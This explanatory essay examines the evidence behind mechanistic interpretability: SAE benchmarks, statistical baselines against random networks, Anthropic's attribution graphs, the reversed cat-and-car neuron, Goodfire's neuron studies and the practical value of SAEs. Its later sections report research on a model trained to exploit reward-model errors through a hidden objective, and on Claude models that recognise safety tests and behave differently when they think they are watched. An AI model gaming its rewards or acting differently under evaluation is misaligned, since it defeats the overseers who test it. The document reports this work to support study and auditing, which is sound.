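In one of the restricted versions that did well, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from where it began. This result shows that a large restriction on what an SAE can learn barely affects its benchmark scores, but not that purely random directions are as good as trained ones, because 37 degrees leaves a lot of room to learn.

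Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, so that they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. Three of the four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. All four mainly found the most common features. A gallery of the recovered features could therefore look excellent without showing that most of the rare ones were missing.

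### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict what was in the photographs. The neuroscientists had deliberately tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by luck, like the 164 lucky features.

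*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from AI research and adds a small experiment. It feeds 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights and looks for patterns of activity that match whether each review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some patterns come out as significant, and a probe also does better than guessing. The correction removes the chance matches, but it does not address the harder cases, in which a result easily beats guessing and an untrained network would produce it too.

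The paper's remedy is to apply the whole method to many randomised copies of the network and see how often they match the real result. In its formula,

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The test accounts for selection only if the random copies go through the same selection, so a researcher who shows the best dozen features of a trained network should compare them with the best dozen from each random copy.

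*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each time:

- **Positive or negative reviews.** Probes on every layer of BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still carries information about which words it received, and some of those words give the answer away.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
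- **The location of places.** In a small Pythia model, the initial representations of place names already allowed a probe to account for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead, so it had learned something about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

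These results mean that the probe's accuracy is not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, although it may have. The tests also take little computation, because 20 random copies are enough to get p below 0.05, and some useful baselines need only one extra run of the model. The paper recommends that researchers also report their uncertainty and the scope of each claim, but exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to come up with hypotheses. It treats as more basic the problem that two incompatible explanations may both beat every random network, as the rival accounts of XOR might, in which case p-values cannot show which one is correct.

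### Anthropic's case studies

The leading modern showcase is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey and colleagues applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They built the graph for each prompt, called an attribution graph, as follows:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, with 30 million features, as a replacement for the model's neurons.
2. For each prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the replacement and the real model. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers copied the attention patterns from the real model, so the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another.
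3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, then removed the ones that contributed little.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining features, gave the features names, and grouped related ones by hand.
5. They went back to the real model, suppressed or swapped those groups, and checked whether its behaviour changed as the graph predicted.

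In one case study, the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answers "Austin". It could have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it could reach the answer in two steps by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contained a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those that promote "Austin", as well as a more direct path. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

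Another showcase result concerns how the model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it" and the model finished the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing those features and adding one for "green" changed which word the model was likely to end on, but only when they did this at the line break. They found signs of planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either the model did not plan or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word, and they could not tell which.

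Chance is a poor explanation for either result. If a set of features only happened to look like "Texas", swapping it for "California" should not make the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, which left less room to adjust their explanation afterwards. The rhyming result also contradicted their own guess. They warn that their intervention method guarantees some of the effects on features inside the model, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

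Lindsey and colleagues describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample. They say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that even the published cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The figure of a quarter is rough, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which results were "satisfying". The rate could be higher or lower on someone else's prompts. After three failures, a scientist who wants to learn how models can work is free to try another prompt, but an investigator who needs to know why a model gave one particular piece of dangerous advice cannot switch to a different case.

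### What one good case can prove

Defenders of showcase results often call them existence proofs, and for some claims one case is enough. The couplet shows that a language model can choose a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. Before that experiment, someone could reasonably have thought that a system trained to predict one word at a time never did this. The couplet would still prove otherwise even if the researchers had searched a thousand poems to find it.

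The same couplet is weak evidence that the model usually plans, and almost no evidence of how often attribution graphs work. Both are claims about rates, so supporting them requires counting failures as well as successes. Safety work involves claims about single cases as well as claims about rates. If an inspector found a mechanism for deceiving users and confirmed it by experiment, that one case could justify holding back a model. If the inspector found nothing, that would be reassuring only if the method rarely misses such mechanisms, which successes alone can't establish.

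Progress is inflated when readers expect more from a method than it delivers on a random case, or when they credit a network with learning something that an untrained network would also appear to have learned. There is good evidence that both have happened. Researchers saw meanings in BERT neurons when random directions seemed equally meaningful, trusted some saliency maps that did not depend on the network's training, and scored SAEs on tests that could not reliably distinguish a trained model from a random one. The evidence that published examples are usually flukes is weaker. Hand-picked parts of InceptionV1 were not significantly easier to understand than random ones, the typical feature in Anthropic's one-layer model did well in a blind rating, and the two case studies from Claude held up in direct experiments on the model.

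Hendrycks and Hiscott's list is also a selection. The five lines of research they review in AI Frontiers all ended in doubt or disappointment, and they do not discuss the curve detectors, which even Casper thought left little room for doubt. A list of failures can show that the field has repeatedly been too confident, but not what share of its findings would fail. Estimating that share would require retesting a random sample of published findings on new data and against untrained networks.

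## What does the cat-and-car neuron show about famous examples?

One of the field's best-known findings concerns a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata reopened the finding in October 2026 and now argues that the neuron detects a V shape.

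### How the neuron became standard evidence

If networks put unrelated concepts into the same neuron, knowing what a neuron responds to reveals little about what the network is doing when that neuron fires. The cat-and-car neuron seemed to be an example of this, and a circuit in the same 2020 article seemed to explain why it happens. In that circuit, a feature for cars appeared to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata recounts that he and Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. The article used the circuit to introduce superposition.

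Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit the article showed and the only one he ever saw. As far as he knows, nobody has published another.

Other evidence also supported the turn to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tiny network at Anthropic that had to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons, which calls for something like superposition. But the researchers had created the shortage of neurons, so the experiment could not establish what large networks do. In 2023, neurons in real language models received low ratings. That October, Bricken and colleagues wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding".

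The two image examples still influenced how people interpreted those ratings. When a rater couldn't make sense of a neuron, researchers could readily attribute this to superposition and had less reason to suspect their tools.

### A shape that cats and cars share

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of the change of mind. Cammarata opened a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times, spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might have in common, and saw the V. A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both have that outline.

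The neuron's other responses are better evidence than this moment of recognition. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it fires for foxes but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Unlike the old description, "cats and cars", the new one gives a reason to expect a response to a pool table.

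Researchers could test the new description much more rigorously, as they did when they showed artificial curves to the curve detectors. They could show this neuron plain drawings of V shapes, along with cats and cars posed so that no V is visible. The result would matter because Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Such a neuron could be said to detect one thing or two, depending on whether one counts the shape or the objects.

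Cammarata reports finding more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suggests trying to describe a puzzling neuron without listing nouns. He also found a neuron in a frontier language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on strings of web code and some Bengali, and thought he had finally found one that responded to an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the strings, he found that they contained "pr" words.

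Such cases show that a neuron can look incoherent because the observer has missed something. They are also easy to collect, since a researcher who keeps looking for a theme will seldom conclude that none exists. In the BERT study, people found a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets from random directions. A theme found after the fact is therefore weak evidence until someone uses it to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

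### Growing or packing?

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. In one example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Superposition would instead combine features because they are unrelated and rarely occur together.

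Each step in the "diy" chain is sensible, but someone who saw only its two ends would call the neuron polysemantic. This is a problem for the old evidence. Cammarata has a problem too, because a long enough chain can connect almost any two things. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need a plausible account of the link as well as evidence of how the neuron developed or how the rest of the network uses it.

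Cammarata's experiments with InceptionV1 come closer to a direct test. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After he made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99–100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, not mixtures of unrelated ones. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. If a shortage of neurons leads a network to pack unrelated concepts together, the small versions should have had many neurons that did so.

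This is stronger evidence than a new interpretation of one neuron, because the result differs from what superposition predicted. But it is still one researcher's judgement of what is legible in one family of image networks.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may occur elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the running total that a language model's layers pass along, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that the running total needs compression much more than the neurons do. The argument applies to well-trained networks close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity does not need to compress anything.

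### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata's essay drew the most attention for its figures on language models. They come from different models and count different things.

| Model | Year | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable by the most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
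| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | About 90% with one main job, about 7% with two related jobs, 2–4% not yet understood |

A neuron's positive activations make up one pole and its negative activations the other. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative therefore counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, about 81% of neurons are clean at both poles, and some of those still do two unrelated jobs.

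thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. GPT-2 XL is an early model and Qwen3-32B a modern one, so the change combines better networks with better tools and a different standard. The two GPT-2 XL figures at least concern the same model. The sample of 500 is also large enough, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the 2026 work used modern AI tools and asked whether a neuron had one main meaning, so the figures cannot show how much of the rise came from looking harder and how much from a more lenient test. Applying the old measure and the new one to the same 500 neurons would separate the two.

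Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on which activations he counts. Including weaker ones tends to add related jobs. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools also sometimes mistake related responses for unrelated ones. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. When Cammarata checked small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, he estimated that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred to give no single score, but early readers felt lost without one.

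### Goodfire's follow-up tests

Goodfire published its technical companion study on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a component called a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. They asked whether strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect, whether each neuron has only a few roles, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

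For the first question, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero. This left 320 of 4,096 neurons active, and the model's loss on ordinary text rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives the right token would typically fall by about 6%. The test measures how much the model relies on its most active neurons, but not whether anyone understands them.

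Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later parts of the network use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". This is a better way to count a neuron's roles than comparing the texts that make it fire, because two texts that look unrelated to a person may lead to the same computation. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but the researchers still conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

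AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In the detection test, a second model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" rules out most of it. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah.

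A judge that scores 95% can also raise many false alarms when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 passages where the neuron fires strongly, and wrongly flag almost 5,000 others.

The simulation test is more demanding, because the judge must predict how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The researchers first ablated a neuron and measured the damage to the model. They then replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much of the damage this undid. In high-activation regimes, the simulations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If ablation did 100 units of damage and at most 80 could be undone, a typical simulation would undo about 58. A vague description that only sounded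 right would tend to score poorly, because the simulated values have to stand in for the real activations inside the model.

In a last test, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. They could hardly have done this unless the descriptions were at least partly right about what drives the neurons. These tests are a considerable improvement on reading a neuron's top examples, which Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown reveals little.

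### Colorado, tornadoes and weak activations

An appendix to the study describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", which may be why they share a neuron. Suppose tornadoes account for one in 500 of its strong activations. The description "Colorado" would then be right 99.8% of the time, and someone who read 50 of those activations at random would have a 90% chance of seeing no tornadoes.

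Tigges and colleagues found the tornado mode, so their methods can detect at least some rare roles. The number they missed is harder to estimate. If a role appears only on a kind of text missing from their collection, they would not detect it, and the description would still get a high score.

testingthewaters (2026) raises this objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking what texts Goodfire used. The post points out that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, so success on familiar text proves little. It proposes tests on gibberish, on "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, on malicious prompts, and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

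Weak activations are a separate concern. Goodfire's descriptions work best where neurons fire strongly, and Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The other 94% matter less individually but could still add up. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 to the running total have as much effect as one neuron that adds 10.

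The ablation test suggests that this effect is not large on average, but there could still be a few severe failures. A rise in loss from 2 to 2.058 might mean that every prediction got slightly worse, or that 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 330 on the hundredth.

Anthropic researchers ran into a similar problem with an earlier design meant to make neurons easier to interpret. They came to think that a later adjustment, which restored the model's performance, had also let superposition back in through smaller activations. A network can therefore seem easy to interpret at its strongest activations but be harder to interpret at weaker ones.

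### An outside check on sparsity

Later in November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. The test fixed the allowed rise in loss at Goodfire's figure of 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token.

In all four families of models without a router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token still rose, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the other three families, it rose by a factor of between 1.4 and 6. At one second per neuron, a person would need more than three days of nonstop work to examine the 286,000 neurons for one token.

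The work also qualifies the original result, because Goodfire's ablation had left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that is active on every token. If that group is counted, Goodfire's method kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it found that the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8%.

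Some of the apparent cleanness of mixture-of-experts models may also come from the router. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, that expert's neurons will look selective because they never receive the rest. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check did not include Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

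### How few neurons does one task need?

The case for neurons predates Cammarata's essay. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, reported sparse neuron circuits about a year earlier. They studied subject–verb agreement, the rule by which "The parents" takes "are" and "The parent" takes "is". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that contributed most to choosing the right verb form, then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

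They scored a circuit by replacing every neuron outside it with its average activation:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is the gap between the model's ratings of the right and wrong verb forms. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. In a second test, the researchers ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the result should be 0. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests, so the neuron circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features.

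Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because researchers measured a layer's output after it combined the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues measured each neuron's activation before that step, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's contribution closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. Neurons are also part of the model itself, so using them avoids the reconstruction error that SAEs introduce.

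The 200 neurons do not contradict the 286,000 that Gemma needs, because keeping all of a model's predictions intact is a far larger task. Arora and colleagues asked only what makes the model switch from "is" to "are", and average activations could supply everything else. Finding a small circuit also does not necessarily mean understanding it, and grammatical agreement in template sentences is a simple case with a known answer.

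Arora and colleagues also repeated a question from one of Anthropic's showcase results, about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a version of Llama 3.1, they found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. They therefore found the two-step mechanism in a second model with a different method, unlike most of the field's famous examples, which have not been confirmed this way.

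### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, considered three reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons: that a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the meaning of activations changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They answered the first by examining what a neuron contributes to the output. For example, one neuron adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel writer, but an automated description of what makes it fire does not mention John.

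Their finding that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases applies only to what a neuron contributes at any one moment. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

To test the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. On the third objection, they agreed that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it. In a second article, they tried using neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models.

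These studies make it hard to argue that neurons are hopeless as a unit of study, but they do not all test the same claim, and none independently confirms the 90% figure. Cammarata counts jobs per pole, Tigges and colleagues count modes per neuron, Shone and Dunlap count concepts added at once, and Arora and colleagues count neurons per task.

### How researchers received the essay

The reaction was unusually divided. An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, and another said the day it was published might be one of the most important in deep learning. One observer, quoted by thezvi, noticed that much of the excitement came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field tended to think the work was fine.

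*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two of the harsher assessments of the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside top models, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

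Potts's first complaint was fair in October, when the language-model figures came from preliminary audits. The November studies partly answer it with measurements that others can repeat, as inneratom-ai did. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer, and also hard to check, since researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a network they understand. But Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right. In the study of the 6502 chip, every transistor was a switch with a simple job, and knowing that explained very little about how the chip ran Donkey Kong.

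According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to Neel Nanda. His complaint about a loose definition is a strong objection to the 90% figure, since almost any neuron will look clean if the category is broad enough. The objection is weaker against the simulation test, which measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations, whether or not people would agree that the neuron has a single meaning.

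Labelling neurons one at a time also does not address Nanda's worry that harmless neurons could be dangerous in combination. A single layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million possible pairs, too many to examine one by one. Circuit tracing reduces the problem by finding the combinations that matter on a particular prompt, but it cannot show that combinations no prompt has yet triggered are safe. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

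Goodfire, whose staff wrote both the essay and the companion study, also has a commercial interest in the answer. Its business is interpretability, so it benefits from claims that networks are easy to understand. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. This interest is a reason to give extra weight to work from elsewhere. Arora and colleagues, who had no part in Goodfire's study, reached a compatible result first. The outside test confirmed that neurons are sparse but made the result less impressive.

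### A correction, or a new showcase?

The episode in some ways resembles a field correcting itself. One of the original authors publicly withdrew the claim, colleagues followed with numerical tests, and within three weeks of the companion study an outsider published a partial replication with less favorable figures.

But it took six years, even though the images were available the whole time. Cammarata says he saw the answer within seconds once he asked the right question. If researchers had routinely retested famous examples, someone would probably have asked it sooner. Instead, many spent years building tools to untangle neurons that may not have needed untangling. That work was not all wasted, since SAEs can still be useful where neurons are clean, but it was a large effort to base partly on a neuron and a circuit that nobody had checked in this way.

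The reversal gives Hendrycks and Hiscott another example of a celebrated finding that did not last, but it also complicates their case. The failed finding had made networks look harder to explain than they may be. If the field's pessimistic findings are as unreliable as its optimistic ones, its past disappointments are weaker evidence that neural networks cannot be understood.

The V-shape neuron has already become a showcase too, and it could mislead in the same way if people treat it as typical. To find out what is typical, researchers would need a random sample of neurons, mixed with random directions and labelled by people who do not know which answer the researchers hope for. The test inputs would also need to include near misses. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

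## What has the field delivered for its cost?

Hendrycks and Hiscott claim in AI Frontiers that the returns from mechanistic interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent." Checking this requires an estimate of what the research has cost and, for each result, some idea of what a cheaper method would have achieved.

### Staff and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed headcount. It lists organisations that do technical AI safety research and estimates each one's full-time staff. The groups it labels as interpretability have 122 people, about a fifth of the total. Groups that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour have 100, and groups working on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model acts against them, have 11.

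These numbers are rough. The post based them on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. It gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers and none of the 30 at Google DeepMind do, although DeepMind has a well-known interpretability team. One commenter thought the true totals for technical safety might be 50–100% higher. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts 30–60 people in one branch of the field alone, which applies light tools to concrete safety problems. A fifth of the staff is a large share for one approach, but much smaller than interpretability's share of the student projects that alarmed Segerie in 2023, which was 14 out of 16.

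Spending is harder to estimate. *Field Building Analysis*, a compiled wiki page, puts philanthropic funding for all AI safety work at $110–130 million in 2024. Astral Codex Ten writes that "tens of millions of dollars" poured into mechanistic interpretability but gives no source. That claim is plausible, since at an assumed $400,000 a year for each of the 122 people, including computing, the field would cost about $49 million a year. None of these figures includes actual spending on the work by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which a good total would need.

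Venture capital is easier to count. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* reports a $50 million round in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports another $150 million in February 2026. Together the two rounds exceed a year of philanthropic funding for all AI safety work. But the investors hope to profit from products, and most would probably not have funded other safety research instead. Goodfire's valuation reflects what they expect the company to earn, so it is not evidence of research results.

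For safety research, the researchers' time may matter more than the money. Someone who spends two years improving SAEs can't spend that time on evaluations or AI control.

### Can SAEs recognise a harmful request?

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled that his team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on SAEs. For the first half of the year, the team tried to improve scores for how well SAEs reconstructed a model's activations, and he doubts he learned much from this. The team then tried a practical task, detecting when a user intends harm.

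Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025. They used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, and trained classifiers on 4,046 harmful and harmless prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to drop its safeguards. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as repeating it in capital letters, so that a classifier could not succeed by spotting nasty words.

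They compared two kinds of probe:

score from activations = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over every number in the activation x

score from an SAE = v₁f₁ + … + vₖfₖ over only k of the SAE's features

Training sets the weights w and v, and a high score means "harmful". The researchers expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts because, if it could use only a few meaningful features, it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

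| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| All the activations | Nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on prompts like those in training, distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| SAE features after extra training of the SAE on chats | Closed about half of the gap to the ordinary probe |
| All the activations, as rebuilt by the SAE | Significantly worse than the originals on unfamiliar prompts |

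The last row suggests that the SAE loses information about harmful intent when it reconstructs the activations. One commenter thought this made the comparison unfair, since a probe on SAE features has strictly less information to work with. Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might have lost, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He took the result as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general, not of SAEs in particular. Nanda replied that he could have accepted a small gap, but that a large one meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE is bad at finding it.

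The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could therefore have relied on formatting instead of harmfulness. The researchers fixed the data, which may have helped the ordinary probes too, but thought they could have found the problem without SAEs.

DeepMind's team then deprioritised fundamental research on SAEs "for the moment" but kept them as a tool. Several projects, its own and other people's, had been disappointing, and it planned to move to other interpretability work, such as studying models trained to deceive. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's article describes the decision correctly in the website version but not in the newsletter edition, although the team did change its broader strategy later in the year.

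Nobody needed to know how Gemma represents harm to train a probe that detects it. Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier should not count as interpretability. This seems right for mechanistic interpretability, because such a probe doesn't explain what the network's parts compute. Its success comes from knowing how to work with activations, a skill many interpretability researchers have.

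### Two broader tests of SAEs

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAEs on many classification datasets, under conditions that should have favoured them, such as very few training examples or wrong labels. Its results therefore depend less on the choice of task than a test on a single task would. SAEs occasionally did best on a single dataset, but adding them to a toolkit of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the toolkit's performance. Simple methods also did about as well as SAEs at finding bad data, the job at which SAEs had looked most promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* points out that few earlier studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods, and that most had measured things like reconstruction error instead.

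AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues at Stanford, tested control as well as detection on two Gemma 2 models. For control, a method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Simply asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) came next. For detection, one of the best methods was a difference of averages:

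d = average activation on text with the concept − average activation on text without it

SAEs were not competitive at either task. Both models were small, and better SAEs might perform better, but the methods that outperformed them also required far fewer resources.

According to Nanda, SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than simple methods once researchers know which concept they want to detect or change. "Roughly nonexistent" is therefore close to a fair description of what SAEs have added for known concepts, and the case for them depends on their use in discovery.

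### The hunt for a hidden objective

In March 2025 Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, which tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Its training included invented documents claiming, for example, that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, and the model began to add chocolate where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

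Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. Their methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

This is a success for auditing, but the role of SAEs is less clear. Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised, which makes interpretability less necessary. However, an auditor who has the weights but not the training data cannot search the documents and might still need an SAE. With only four teams and one deliberately built model, the game also provides little evidence about which tool is best.

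In a similar case, Marks and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without any data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it looked, but he still thinks that most of the value of interpretability lies in such problems, where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted reasoning. For instance, a model that says what it believes and one that says what its user believes give the same answers whenever the user is right. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would come up in practice if people put as much effort into collecting data as they now put into interpretability.

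### Removing a model's awareness of a test

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour in 2025, the model seemed to behave perfectly. Nanda explains that it had recognised the tests. The researchers took its activations on a prompt like "you're in a test", subtracted those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", and used the difference as a steering direction:

d = x(test) − x(real user)

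x′ = x − c · d

Here x′ is the activation after steering and c is the steering strength. With this direction removed, Sonnet seemed to stop treating the scenarios as tests, and the researchers could resume looking for misbehaviour.

This example has the clearest use of any here in checking the safety of a commercial model. A prompt would have been a poor substitute, because insisting that a situation is real may make a model more suspicious. But the method is essentially AxBench's difference of averages, applied to a pair of prompts. Nanda considers the work impactful and says the older ambition of near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to it.

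The lack of a mechanism does leave a gap in the evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic repeated the exercise on a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview. A probe suggested that the model was aware of being tested 8–17% of the time. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperating with harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The blog points out that nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. The direction alone can't settle this, but an account of how the model recognises a test and uses that information could.

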